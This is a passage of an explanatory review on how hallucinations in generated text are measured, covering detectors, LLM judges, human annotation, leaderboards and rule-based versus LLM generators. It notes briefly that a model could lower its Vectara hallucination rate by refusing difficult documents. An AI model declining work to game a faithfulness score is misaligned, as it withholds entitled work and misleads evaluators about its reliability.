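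Reiter was surprised that BLEU predicted human ratings of translations reasonably well. In the discussion below his post, he suggested that translation systems might invent content rarely but make serious errors when they do, which would hardly affect an average score. He proposed that researchers instead extract the content of a text and check that all of it is genuine.

### Checks against a record or table

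For restaurant descriptions, a slot-matching script can do this with a list of search patterns for each field. This short script is invented.

```
eatType = coffee shop    "coffee shop", "café"
eatType = pub            "pub"
priceRange = low         "low price", "cheap"
near = The Bakers        "The Bakers"
```

The script searches the text for every pattern and compares the fields it finds with the record. Researchers can then calculate an error rate:

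slot error rate = (missing + added + wrong + repeated fields) / fields in the record

The Cotto record has three fields, so TGEN's addition of a low price range counts as one error in three, a rate of 33%. SHEFF2's use of "pub" also gives 33% if the script counts it once, as a wrong value.

This kind of script misses any addition that nobody wrote a pattern for. It would assign "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers with live jazz" an error rate of zero, because the records have no field for music. It would also miss a low price described as "easy on the wallet", and it would wrongly report an added price in "Cotto is not cheap to reach by taxi".

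Match reports express too many kinds of facts for a short list of patterns to cover, so researchers can train a program to extract relations from the text and look them up in the table of statistics. Suppose a report states that Ruiz had 24 points and 7 rebounds, and the table lists 24 points and 9 rebounds. The program pairs the name with each number and extracts the relations (Ruiz, points, 24) and (Ruiz, rebounds, 7). Only the first is in the table, so half of the extracted relations are correct.

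But the program can only find errors in the kinds of relations it has learned to extract. It extracts nothing from "her best game of the season", for example, which a table for one match cannot support. It also reports an error where the text has none if it attaches a number to the wrong player. Reiter pointed out that these methods rely on assumptions about what the input contains and how sentences express it, so a method for restaurants does not transfer directly to basketball.

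### Checks against a document

When the source is a document, researchers often use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, call a claim faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to the document. The classifier estimates

P(faithful | document, claim)

and researchers flag the claim if the probability is below a threshold, such as 0.5. Developers train these classifiers on pairs of documents and claims with known labels. AlignScore, a small one with 355 million parameters, learned from 4.7 million examples.

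Si and colleagues note that older entailment models had trouble with fine-grained errors. One invented adjective in a long, otherwise supported sentence may barely lower the sentence's score.

Other detectors generate questions from a summary and try to answer them from the source. One, FEQA, generates questions about names and other entities. If the source gives a different answer or none, FEQA flags the entity as a hallucination. It can therefore miss errors in other parts of the sentence.

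*Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products* (Marfurt and Henderson, 2022) gives the example of a summary that says the former boxing champion Mike Tyson lived in a "gaudy, abandoned mansion" in Ohio. The article describes the mansion's present state, not its state when Tyson lived there. Questions about Tyson and Ohio would miss this error because their answers would be right, and a search for unfamiliar words would miss it because the summary took its words from the article.

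Many researchers split a text into single claims before they check it. "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop near The Bakers" becomes the claims that Cotto is cheap, that it is a coffee shop, and that it is near The Bakers. The sentence fails if any claim fails, so the check catches an invented price even when the other details are supported.

When Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims in 12 test datasets, the average score of each of ten detectors changed by at most half a point out of 100. The datasets already consisted of separate claims, however, so splitting might help more with whole summaries.

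Splitting a statement into separate claims can also remove an error. One of Asgari and colleagues' notes linked chest pain to stress without support from the source. If a program split that statement into "the patient has chest pain" and "the patient is stressed", the source could support both claims, and neither would contain the invented link.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the output and instructions, and writes a verdict. It needs no special training and handles paraphrases well, but its training data may include the same facts as that of the model it judges. If a summary adds that the 46th Booker Prize was the 2014 prize, a judge trained on data containing that fact may mark the date as supported even though the source doesn't give it.

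Judges may also favour models from their own family. To reduce this bias, Google DeepMind (2024) combined the verdicts of three judges from different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in FACTS Grounding, a test of how well responses stick to a document. Combining verdicts cannot remove errors that all three judges make.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM judge's verdicts with people's in a related test where models answer questions about images. The judge found 78% of the contradictions that people had found. But people had found a contradiction in only 63% of the cases the judge flagged, so more than a third of its flags were false alarms by the human standard. We can't infer from these figures how accurate the judges in the document test are, because checking a text against an image is a different task.

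Examples can make an LLM judge more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which gives the judge examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other summaries of the same source. The judge can then look for mistakes that this source tends to cause. However, people must first annotate several outputs for each source, which makes adding new documents laborious.

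### Human annotation

Researchers measure the accuracy of all these programs against the judgments of human annotators, who read the source and mark unsupported words or sentences in the output. People can recognise additions of any kind, including invented details and links, but they are slow and disagree with one another.

Marfurt and Henderson had annotators label each of the 2,100 words in 150 summary sentences. The annotators agreed with the majority label 94.6% of the time, a high figure because most words were obviously not hallucinated. Agreement on hallucinations, as defined by Maynez and colleagues, was lower, at 86.3% for extrinsic ones and 73.9% for intrinsic ones.

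Suppose two annotators each flag a random 5% of sentences without reading them. They will agree on 90.5% of the sentences (0.95² + 0.05²), nearly all of which neither has flagged. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

agreement beyond chance = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the annotators agreed on 95% of the sentences, their agreement beyond chance would be only 0.47.

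Low agreement between annotators makes small differences between systems hard to detect. If one annotator finds additions in 5% of summaries and another finds them in 8% of the same summaries, we cannot conclude much from a two-point difference between systems that different people checked. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, as when everyone who first checked the Booker Prize summary mistakenly accepted the date.

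Errors in human labels also limit what we can learn about detectors, because even a perfect detector would appear wrong on every mislabelled example. Si and colleagues cite an analysis that found 9.1% of the examples in two widely used test collections were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled, so they used a cleaned version of both collections.

### Words, sentences and whole texts

If a ten-sentence summary contains one false claim, the error rate is 10% when counted by sentence and 100% when counted by summary. Marfurt and Henderson show how much the choice of unit matters in practice. They adapted human annotations of 250 news summaries generated by BART and reported the same hallucinations in three units.

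| Unit | Number with a hallucination | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 57 | 15,700 | 0.4% |
| Sentences | 31 | 897 | 3.5% |
| Summaries | 23 | 250 | 9.2% |

The rate per summary is about 25 times the rate per word. Only 26 of the 57 words were extrinsic, so a study that counted only additions would report even lower rates.

If errors occur independently, with probability p in each of n sentences, the share of texts with at least one error is

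1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The summaries averaged 3.6 sentences, so at a rate of 3.5% per sentence, we would expect errors in about 12% of summaries. The actual share was 9.2%, because some summaries had more than one affected sentence.

The formula also shows why longer texts look worse when researchers count whole texts. With a 1% chance of an error per sentence, about 10% of ten-sentence summaries and 40% of fifty-sentence summaries would contain at least one error. If researchers count sentences instead, padding a summary with safe, obvious statements can lower the error rate.

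Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in medical notes, which amounts to 42 hallucinations per 100 notes because the notes are long. A hospital that wants to know how many notes need correcting should use a rate per note, while a rate per statement is more useful to a doctor who is about to rely on a single statement.

### The accuracy of current detectors

Si and colleagues compared their own detector, FaithLens, with general language models and other specialised detectors on 12 sets of documents and claims. The measure was macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged claims that deserved it) with recall (the share of claims deserving a flag that got one):

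F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful claims, so a detector that ignores the rarer kind scores poorly. If 90% of claims are faithful, a detector that calls every claim faithful is right 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 47 out of 100.

| Detector | Type | Average | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
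| FaithLens | Specialised, 8 billion parameters | 86.4 | 79.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | General language model | 86.1 | 72.7 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | General language model | 84.4 | 76.8 | 92.1 |
| MiniCheck | Specialised, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o | General language model | 76.1 | 62.3 | 86.9 |
| AlignScore | Specialised, 355 million parameters | 75.6 | 45.7 | 92.2 |

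A detector's average score is a poor guide to how well it will work on a new kind of document, because performance varies widely between tasks. AlignScore did almost as well as the best detectors on one set but worse than chance on another, a set of news summaries. FaithLens and GPT-5.2 both did worst on summaries of articles from XSum, the collection whose journalists often added outside facts.

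FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but checking 1,200 claims cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. FaithLens labels a claim only as faithful or hallucinated, so a count based on its verdicts cannot separate additions from contradictions. Si and colleagues explain that it uses only two labels because existing datasets do not share a set of finer categories.

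Finding the exact words that are wrong is much harder. Marfurt and Henderson tested several detectors on the 250 BART summaries, using a measure of precision and recall on which random guessing would score about 0.004. FEQA scored 0.006, and an entailment model that checks grammatical links between words scored 0.016, though neither was designed to judge single words. A simple program that flagged every word absent from the article scored 0.068.

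The paper's own method did best, with 0.178. It looks for words that BART did not copy from the article, and especially for phrases where BART's next-word prediction was very uncertain at the start. All the detectors struggled with intrinsic hallucinations. These tests used an early summarisation model and detectors from 2022 or before, so current detectors probably do better. Rare errors are still harder to find than common ones.

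### Leaderboards for documents

Several organisations regularly rank language models by how faithfully they keep to a supplied text. One of the best-known rankings comes from Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. In late 2025 it replaced its original 1,000 test documents with more than 7,700 new ones because the leading models' scores had become too similar. The new documents cover fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara keeps them private so that developers cannot train models on them.

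Each model receives a document with instructions to summarise it using only the information it contains, without inferring anything. This is stricter than Maynez and colleagues' definition, which allows inferences that the document supports. The summary may be up to 20% as long as the document. HHEM, Vectara's own detector, then gives the summary a score from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

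hallucination rate = summaries scored below 0.5 / documents that the model summarised

Refusals do not count, so a model could lower its rate by declining difficult documents. Vectara publishes the share of documents each model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the documents.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara describes these as "thinking" models. Reasoning might lead to more additions, but the models also differ in many other ways, including how much they write, and a longer summary has more chances to include an addition.

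The same effect may partly explain why longer documents had higher rates, since the length limit allows longer summaries of them. Complex documents, such as technical manuals, also had higher rates than simple ones.

HHEM may miss many hallucinations. In March 2026, Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page that collects benchmark results, listed a Vectara detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9%. Everything the detector flagged on that test was a real hallucination, but it missed nearly three quarters of the hallucinations present. The page does not give the detector's version, which may differ from the commercial one used for the leaderboard. The result is still a reason to treat the published rates as estimates that need correcting for the detector's errors.

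Vectara also runs a ranking that uses FaithJudge as the judge and covers answers to questions and descriptions of data as well as summaries. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates for 12 selected models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.1%. We cannot compare these rates directly with those in Vectara's other ranking because the tasks and the judge are different.

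Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*, people wrote the tasks, which include summarising, answering questions and rephrasing, and checked that none required expert knowledge, mathematics or creativity.

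LLM judges first reject any response that does not fulfil the request. They then accept a response only if the document supports all of it. The first step prevents a model from scoring well with short, empty answers. It also means that subtracting the score from 100% does not give a hallucination rate, because some rejected responses may be faithful but unhelpful.

The table gives some of the scores that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 for the second version of the test, which uses improved judges.

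| Model | Responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the test cannot reliably rank Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro against each other. Some newer models scored lower than older ones, with Gemini 3 Pro below Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 almost 20 points below GPT-5. Reasoning before answering does not explain the order either, because GPT-4.1, which does not do this, scored lower than GPT-5 but higher than o3.

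A single score can also hide which kinds of error a model makes. In the image test, Cheng and colleagues report separately how often responses contained the essential facts and how often they avoided contradictions. Gemini 3 Pro included the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68.4% against 59.9%), but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 57.3%). Their combined scores were close, at 46.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5. Models with similar FACTS Grounding scores may likewise differ in whether they leave out information or add unsupported information.

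By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.2%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. More capable models have since overtaken all the models in these rankings, but the results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 give little reason to assume that greater capability alone makes a model more faithful.

These published results cover only language models, as is normal for such leaderboards. They include no system that cannot add content, such as a program that copies the first three sentences of each document. Almost any hallucination that a detector reported in that program's summaries would be a false alarm. Without such a baseline, we cannot tell how much of a rate like 3.3% comes from the model and how much from the detector's false alarms. In tests that ask for descriptions of data, a rule-based generator could be the baseline.

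## Counts against rule-based text generators

A rule-based generator could be the baseline that the leaderboards lack, but few researchers have run both kinds of system on the same data. In early comparisons, hand-written templates were usually more accurate than the neural networks of the time. The evidence comparing rule-based systems with large language models is limited and mixed. In two small studies where people counted the unsupported facts, one rule-based system produced more of them than a prompted model, and the other produced none.

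### Basketball reports

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, compared a template with several neural networks at writing reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. The tables have 628 entries on average. The networks learned from part of a dataset that pairs about 4,900 such tables with journalists' reports. The template has an opening sentence about the two teams, one sentence for each of the six highest scorers, and a closing sentence.

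As described in the previous section, Wiseman and colleagues measured accuracy with a program that extracted relations from each report and checked them against the table.

| System | Extracted relations that match the table | Correct relations per report | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.3% | 49.6 | 6.8 |
| Best neural network | 71.8% | 12.8 | 14.5 |
| Two other neural networks | 60–61% | 9–11 | 11–13 |

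These figures imply that the template made about one mismatch for every three reports, while the best network made about five per report. The network's BLEU score was nevertheless twice as high as the template's.

The metric probably favours the template, because a program can easily analyse its repetitive sentences. Even the journalists' reports matched the table only 92% of the time, so some mismatches are likely extraction errors.

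The metric also missed an addition that the template made in every report. The template's closing sentence always has one team playing next at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the other travelling to play the Bulls, whatever the data contain. If we count reports instead of relations, the template's rate of additions is 100%, although deleting that sentence would fix this. The metric could miss additions by the networks too. One network wrote that the Houston Rockets had won at home, although the same report had them losing in Salt Lake City.

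*Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) later reported a bug in the code that calculates these scores, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The template was still the most accurate system after the correction. In *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (2021), human raters counted the errors. The template had the fewest contradictions in both basketball and baseball reports, but its small lead over the best neural system could be due to chance. The counts exclude unsupported facts, which the researchers asked the raters to ignore.

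### Restaurant descriptions

Dušek and colleagues counted additions in the E2E challenge by asking crowd workers whether each description added or missed information, and by running a script that searches for known phrases. The table shows the percentage of descriptions with each error for seven of the 21 systems they evaluated.

| System | Method | Additions (workers) | Additions (script) | Omissions (workers) | Omissions (script) |
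|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA | Hand-written templates | 19% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| DANGNT | Rules | 9% | 0% | 17% | 12% |
| FORGe1 | Rules | 12% | 0% | 23% | 8% |
| TR2 | Templates extracted from training texts | 13% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| SLUG (overall winner) | Neural | 9% | 5% | 18% | 8% |
| GONG | Neural | 7% | 6% | 20% | 4% |
| TGEN | Neural | 8% | 5% | 24% | 18% |

The two methods' results differ most for TUDA, the template system that Puzikov and Gurevych entered. The script detected no added or missing information in its outputs, but the workers marked added information more often in its outputs than in those of any other system in the competition.

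The script's results are probably more accurate than the workers'. Dušek and colleagues did not check the workers' answers and expected some noise. The workers reported additions in at least 7% of the descriptions from every system, including several systems for which the script found none. TUDA also wrote the longest descriptions, which gave workers more text to object to. However, the script can only find additions that match its patterns, and TUDA's few fixed phrases were probably easy for it to parse.

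A later check also suggests that the workers reported too many additions. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) manually examined the output of versions of TGEN on 100 records and found no additions or wrong values, only omissions and slight fluency problems.

TR2's result shows that a template-based system can add unsupported information when the wording of its templates includes it. TR2's templates came from the training texts, some of which contained information that the records lacked. By the script's count, TR2 had about twice as many additions as the three neural systems in the table.

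### Rules that imitate human-written texts

In two later studies, a language model writes the rules, but the finished generator runs without it. Both studies use WebNLG, a dataset that pairs sets of triples with human-written descriptions.

Warczyński and colleagues presented the first of these systems at a conference in September 2024. Each of its rules handles one exact combination of relations, such as birthplace and birth year. When no rule matches the whole input, the program applies the rule that covers the most triples, then does the same with the remaining triples.

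To build the rules, the researchers went through the training examples and skipped those that existing rules already covered. For each remaining example:

1. Llama 3 70B received the triples and the human-written text, and wrote a few lines of Python to produce that text from the triples.
2. The researchers' program ran the code and compared its output with the human-written text.
3. If the two differed by no more than about five edits, the rule joined the list. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character.
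4. Otherwise, Llama had two chances to correct the code and then one fresh start, after which the program skipped the example.

This produced 3,408 rules. Llama then generated triples and texts for combinations of two to four related relations, and the same procedure turned them into about 110,000 more rules. The extra rules hardly changed the automatic quality scores.

The comparison in step 3 measures how similar a rule's output is to the human-written text, and does not check whether the triples support either. Changing "low" to "high" takes only four edits, so a rule that reversed a price range could pass. If the human-written text contains more than a few characters of content that is not in the triples, a rule has to reproduce that content to pass.

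One of the published rules describes a person's birth, university and award. It puts the word "prestigious" before the name of any award and refers to everybody as "he". Another rule, written to match a text about a web company, describes every company as offering "applications" in its industry and producing "services", so it would describe a dairy as offering applications in the food industry and producing cheese services.

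### Programs tested for unsupported facts

Lango and Dušek changed this procedure in December 2025. Their method uses no human-written descriptions. Instead, a language model works in several roles, each with its own prompt:

1. As test writer, it receives a list of the relations with an example of each, and makes up sets of triples as test inputs until at least three tests cover every relation.
2. As designer, it decides which functions the program needs.
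3. As programmer, it writes the functions one at a time.
4. As evaluator, it reads the program's output for each test and decides whether the output states every fact in the input and nothing else. Llama 3.3 70B always has this role.
5. As analyst, it studies the failures and decides whether to rewrite particular functions or start again with a new design.

The cycle repeats until the program passes every test or 25 rounds have run, or 10 rounds when GPT-4.1 writes the code. Lango and Dušek ran the whole procedure three times and kept the program that passed the most tests. They needed 16 programs for WebNLG, one for each subject area.

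### Human counts in the two studies

Both studies compared the rules with two language models. One was a version of Llama that received only the triples and a request to describe them. The other was BART, which the researchers had trained on WebNLG's human-written texts. Experts in text generation checked 75 outputs per system in the first study and 100 in the second. In the first study, the experts did not know which system had produced each output.

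A major hallucination is a fact that the data do not support, including additions and contradictions. A minor hallucination is an error such as a misspelled name. The table shows the percentage of outputs with each type.

| Error | First study: rules | First study: Llama 3 70B | First study: BART | Second study: program | Second study: Llama 3.3 70B | Second study: BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
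| Major hallucination | 13% | 7% | 33% | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Minor hallucination | 4% | 8% | 20% | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Omission | 8% | 7% | 19% | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical | 13% | 19% | 16% | 19% | 22% | 20% |
| Repetition | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% | 2% | 8% |

The rules in the first study produced significantly fewer major hallucinations than BART (p = 0.006), but twice as many as Llama 3. Warczyński and colleagues think the rules accumulated errors from the texts that Llama had generated for the extra combinations and from mistakes in the code. They add that Llama may have been trained on WebNLG's texts, which would make it look better than it is.

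The program in the second study had no hallucinations of either kind and omitted facts as often as Llama 3.3, so leaving out more facts does not explain its lack of hallucinations.

In the two studies combined, the rule-based systems and the prompted Llama models each produced major hallucinations in 10 of 175 outputs. The systems differ too much for this to be a meaningful average rate, but it shows that we cannot assume a generator will produce fewer unsupported facts than a language model just because it uses rules.

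### Differences between the two sets of rules

Several changes could explain the drop from 13% to 0%, and neither study tested them separately.

- *Source of the wording.* The first system's rules had to imitate particular texts, including any additions in them. The second system had no such texts to copy.
- *Acceptance test.* The second system's tests looked for unsupported facts, while the first system's test only measured similarity to a text.
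- *Structure.* The first system has a separate rule for each combination of relations, so a mistake in a rarely used rule can go unnoticed. In the second, the same functions handle many different inputs, so each test exercises more of the code that later inputs will use.
- *Model.* GPT-4.1 wrote the code for the program that the experts checked, while Llama 3 70B wrote the earlier rules.

There is some evidence that the model was not the main reason. Lango and Dušek also had three open models write programs, and used Llama 3.3 to check the outputs for additions. On the standard WebNLG test, Llama 3.3 found additions in 2.9% of outputs from GPT-4.1's program, 1.9% from Qwen 2.5's and 4.9% from its own. All three rates are well below 13%, although counts by an LLM judge are not directly comparable with human counts.

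### How much a count of 0 against 5 can tell us

A system that produces no errors in 100 outputs may still make some. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent outputs is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For Llama 3.3, five errors in 100 outputs are compatible with a true rate between about 1.6% and 11.3%. (The corresponding two-sided limit for the program is 3.6%, so the two ranges overlap.)

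The hand check of 100 records found no additions in TGEN's descriptions, but TGEN gave Cotto a low price range in the original competition.

We can compare the program and Llama 3.3 more precisely, because both described the same 100 sets of triples. Only the inputs on which one system made an error and the other did not provide evidence about which is better. There were five of these, and Llama made the error every time. If the two systems were equally reliable, each of the five would be like a coin toss, so the probability of a result this one-sided in either direction is

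p = 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625

This p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. One more such error by Llama would have lowered it to 0.03. Llama had seven minor hallucinations and the program had none (p = 0.016), which is stronger evidence, but many of the seven may be spelling mistakes rather than invented facts.

In the first study, Warczyński and colleagues do not report how often the rules and Llama failed on the same input, so we have to treat the two samples as independent. The test they used for BART then gives a p-value of about 0.28 for ten errors against five, in 75 outputs each. Neither study therefore establishes whether rules or a prompted model is more reliable, although the second comes close.

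Larger samples would be easy to generate but expensive to have people check. Lango and Dušek's program described the entire WebNLG test set in seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama 3.3 took 106 minutes on a graphics processor. People would have to check about 3,000 outputs to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which Reiter considers unacceptable in medicine.

### Results on swapped and invented names

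Lango and Dušek also ran their systems on the 2024 competition data, which contains true, swapped and invented names. Nobody checked these outputs by hand, so the results depend on Llama 3.3's judgments. The table compares Llama's own descriptions with those from the four programs, each written by a different model.

| Names | System | Additions | Omissions | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Llama 3.3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 98% |
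| True | Programs | 2.1–5.0% | 4.0–12.7% | 63–73% |
| Swapped | Llama 3.3 | 20.9% | 8.0% | 82% |
| Swapped | Programs | 5.4–7.1% | 9.1–13.8% | 39–52% |
| Invented | Llama 3.3 | 1.8% | 9.6% | 94% |
| Invented | Programs | 3.0–6.5% | 6.6–20.8% | 55–74% |

Llama added content about as often as the programs did with true names, and less often with invented names. It did worse than the programs only with swapped names, adding content three to four times as often. This evidence suggests that rules have the largest advantage when data conflict with what a model has learned, as when a record contains a mistake or describes a recent change.

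The trade-off is that the programs' language is clumsier. All four also omitted more than Llama did when the names were swapped. Unfamiliar date formats caused some of the programs' errors.

Llama 3.3 was not an impartial evaluator, because it assessed its own descriptions and was also used to determine which programs passed their tests. On the standard test, where human counts are available, its results roughly matched them. It found additions in 2.9% of outputs from GPT-4.1's program, 4.4% of its own outputs and 51% of BART's, while the experts found major hallucinations in 0%, 5% and 40%, respectively.

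Outputs with swapped names may be harder to judge. The judge might mark "Chopin was born in Japan" as unsupported even when the record gives Japan, because Chopin was actually born in Poland. The rule-based programs contain no information about Chopin, so swapping names should not make them add more unsupported content. The judge nevertheless found additions in 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points more of their outputs with swapped names than with true ones. Llama's rate rose by 18.2 points. If the judge made the same mistakes on Llama's outputs as on the programs' outputs, Llama's real increase would be about 14 to 16 points.

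That assumption may be too generous. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges rate the faithfulness of the same descriptions from 1 to 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro rated descriptions of swapped data 0.18 points lower than descriptions of true data. The difference was only 0.05 points for Kimi K3, whose ratings agreed better with human ratings. A poor judge can therefore make models look much more sensitive to swapped names than they are, and Llama 3.3 is older than both judges.

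A second dataset, OpenDialKG, contains triples taken from conversations. On this dataset, the judge found additions in 1.3% of the outputs from GPT-4.1's program and omissions in 2.2%, compared with 3.0% and 6.3% for the prompted Llama 3.3. The other three programs had additions in 1.8% to 5.6% of outputs and omissions in 7.5% to 14.6%. A program's advantage over a prompted model therefore depends partly on which model wrote the program.

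### No comparison with the best current models

There seems to be no published comparison of a rule-based generator with a 2026 frontier model. The strongest prompted model in the human counts above is Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024.

*DeepFaith* (2026) compared a template with an older model, LLaMA-2-13B from 2023, on reports of cyberattacks. The rate of invented events was 5.2% for the template and 21.4% for the model with an ordinary prompt. With structured evidence and a check of its output, the model's rate was 6.1%. The template left out important evidence at a rate of 22.5%.

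These figures are hard to interpret, because the paper also reports that 28% of the template's claims lacked support in the evidence, compared with 32% of the model's. The two measures have nearly the same definition, so the template's results on them should not differ this much.

Studies of newer models suggest that unsupported facts have become rare in simple data-to-text tasks, but these studies include no rule-based system. Kochelka and colleagues tested nine open models on 2,847 sets of triples about Czech and Slovak subjects, with descriptions in four languages. The language model Kimi K3, used as a judge, flagged hallucinations in 0.6% to 0.7% of outputs from the two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, compared with 1.3% to 2.4% for medium-sized models and 3.6% to 12.8% for small ones.

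DeepSeek's figures for the two largest models were much higher, at 3.2% to 10.7%. Kochelka and colleagues warn that such error labels are less stable than the judges' overall scores. The lower figures would put these models well below the 5% that experts found for Llama 3.3, while the higher ones would suggest little or no improvement.

Low rates from LLM judges may also be misleading because the judges miss some kinds of error. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared two such judges with human labels for 220 descriptions in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*. The judges detected omissions and contradictions but not unsupported elaboration, the error most relevant here. According to the human labels, a prompted model and a model trained on the dataset had faithfulness problems in a similar share of outputs. The trained model's errors were mostly omissions and corrupted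 facts, while the prompted model's were mostly elaborations.

A comparison with current models would therefore need human checking and a much larger sample. If a model adds content in 0.6% of its outputs and a rule-based program never does, researchers would need about 1,000 inputs to expect six errors, the fewest that could show a significant difference in the paired test. People would have to check about 2,000 outputs, compared with 300 in Lango and Dušek's study.

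## Whether the rule-based baseline is zero

Rule-based generators can add content that their input does not support, so we cannot assume that their rate of additions is zero. The true rate is hard to measure because human raters and LLM judges also flag additions in texts that contain none. A program known to be faithful is still useful as a baseline for measuring a judge's false alarms.

### How rules go beyond the input

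A program's rules and data can both contain more than the record it is describing. The program can therefore produce unsupported content even if, as the usual argument for rules holds, it can state only what its rules and data contain.

| Source of the error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A rule states something the record lacks | Every award becomes "prestigious" | Addition |
| A rule misreads a relation | A novel's language becomes the language it "speaks" | Usually a contradiction |
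| No rule exists, so a default applies | "Aarhus Airport elevation above the sea level is 25.0" | Faithful but clumsy text |
| A grader misjudges a faithful text | A rater marks the airport sentence down for accuracy | No error in the text |

Lapalme (2020), in *RDFJSREALB*, describes a generator with 200 hand-written templates for the most common relations. From six triples about the astronaut Alan Shepard, it wrote that Shepard was born in New Hampshire "and he was a crew member of Apollo 14". The triples do not give Shepard's gender, so the program looks it up in DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. If no gender is listed there, the program writes "it", even for a person. Jobanputra and Demberg (2024), in *TeamSaarLST at the GEM'24 Data-to-text Task*, also note that the data lack gender and that systems have to infer it. Strictly speaking, the input therefore does not support "he",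 though the word is correct and few readers would mind it.

Without the lookup, errors could be more frequent. Lapalme counted 8,855 references to males and 900 to females in the training data, but 768 and 669 in the test data. A rule that writes "he" for everyone, as one rule in Warczyński and colleagues' program does, would be wrong for 9% of these references in the training data and 47% in the test data. A faulty rule's error rate depends on how often the input triggers the fault, so it can be low on one dataset and high on another.

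Some rules fail because one relation has several meanings. Lapalme's program has a single set of templates for each relation name, whatever the subject. The relation "language" can mean the language a book is written in or a language a politician speaks, and Lapalme notes that these need different templates.

A description of Marcus Aurelius from the 2024 data-to-text competition contains two errors. The input triples give Alexander of Cotiaeum as his teacher and Roman emperor as the position he held. The description contradicts the triples by saying that he supervised Alexander. It also says that he "plays in Roman emperor". The competition report does not name the system, but a template for footballers' positions would produce that phrase.

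When Lapalme's program has no template for a relation, it splits the relation's name into words and puts "is" before the value, as in the sentence about Aarhus Airport. It did this in fewer than 10% of cases in the training and development data but in 24% in the test data. This default adds almost nothing to the triple, not even a unit for the elevation. Lapalme estimates that writing the missing templates would have taken about 30 minutes, but the competition rules did not allow it.

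A developer can choose between a clumsy but faithful default and a more fluent template that may be wrong. Lango and Dušek's programs produced no hallucinations in the outputs that experts checked, but the two still warn that such programs may generate false text and need thorough testing before use.

### Ratings in the 2024 competition

*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the human ratings for the whole competition. One entry, RDFpyrealb, used only rules. *pyrealb at the GEM’24 Data-to-text Task* (Lapalme, 2024) describes it as fast, predictable and easy to adapt to new subjects.

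The competition had six English datasets. Three used relations from DBpedia, as in WebNLG, and three used relations from another database, Wikidata. For each database, one dataset had true names, one had swapped names and one had invented names. The organisers evaluated 180 outputs per system in each dataset. At least two crowd workers rated each output from 1 to 7 on four criteria, and four language models rated the same outputs with the same instructions.

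The table gives the averages for the six systems that described all six datasets. Higher scores are better, so a high score for "no additions" means that raters saw little unsupported content.

| System | Method | No additions (people) | No additions (LLM judges) | No omissions (people) | Fluency (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Language model with retrieved examples | 5.66 | 6.80 | 5.89 | 5.98 |
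| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules and a language model | 5.60 | 6.83 | 5.58 | 5.78 |
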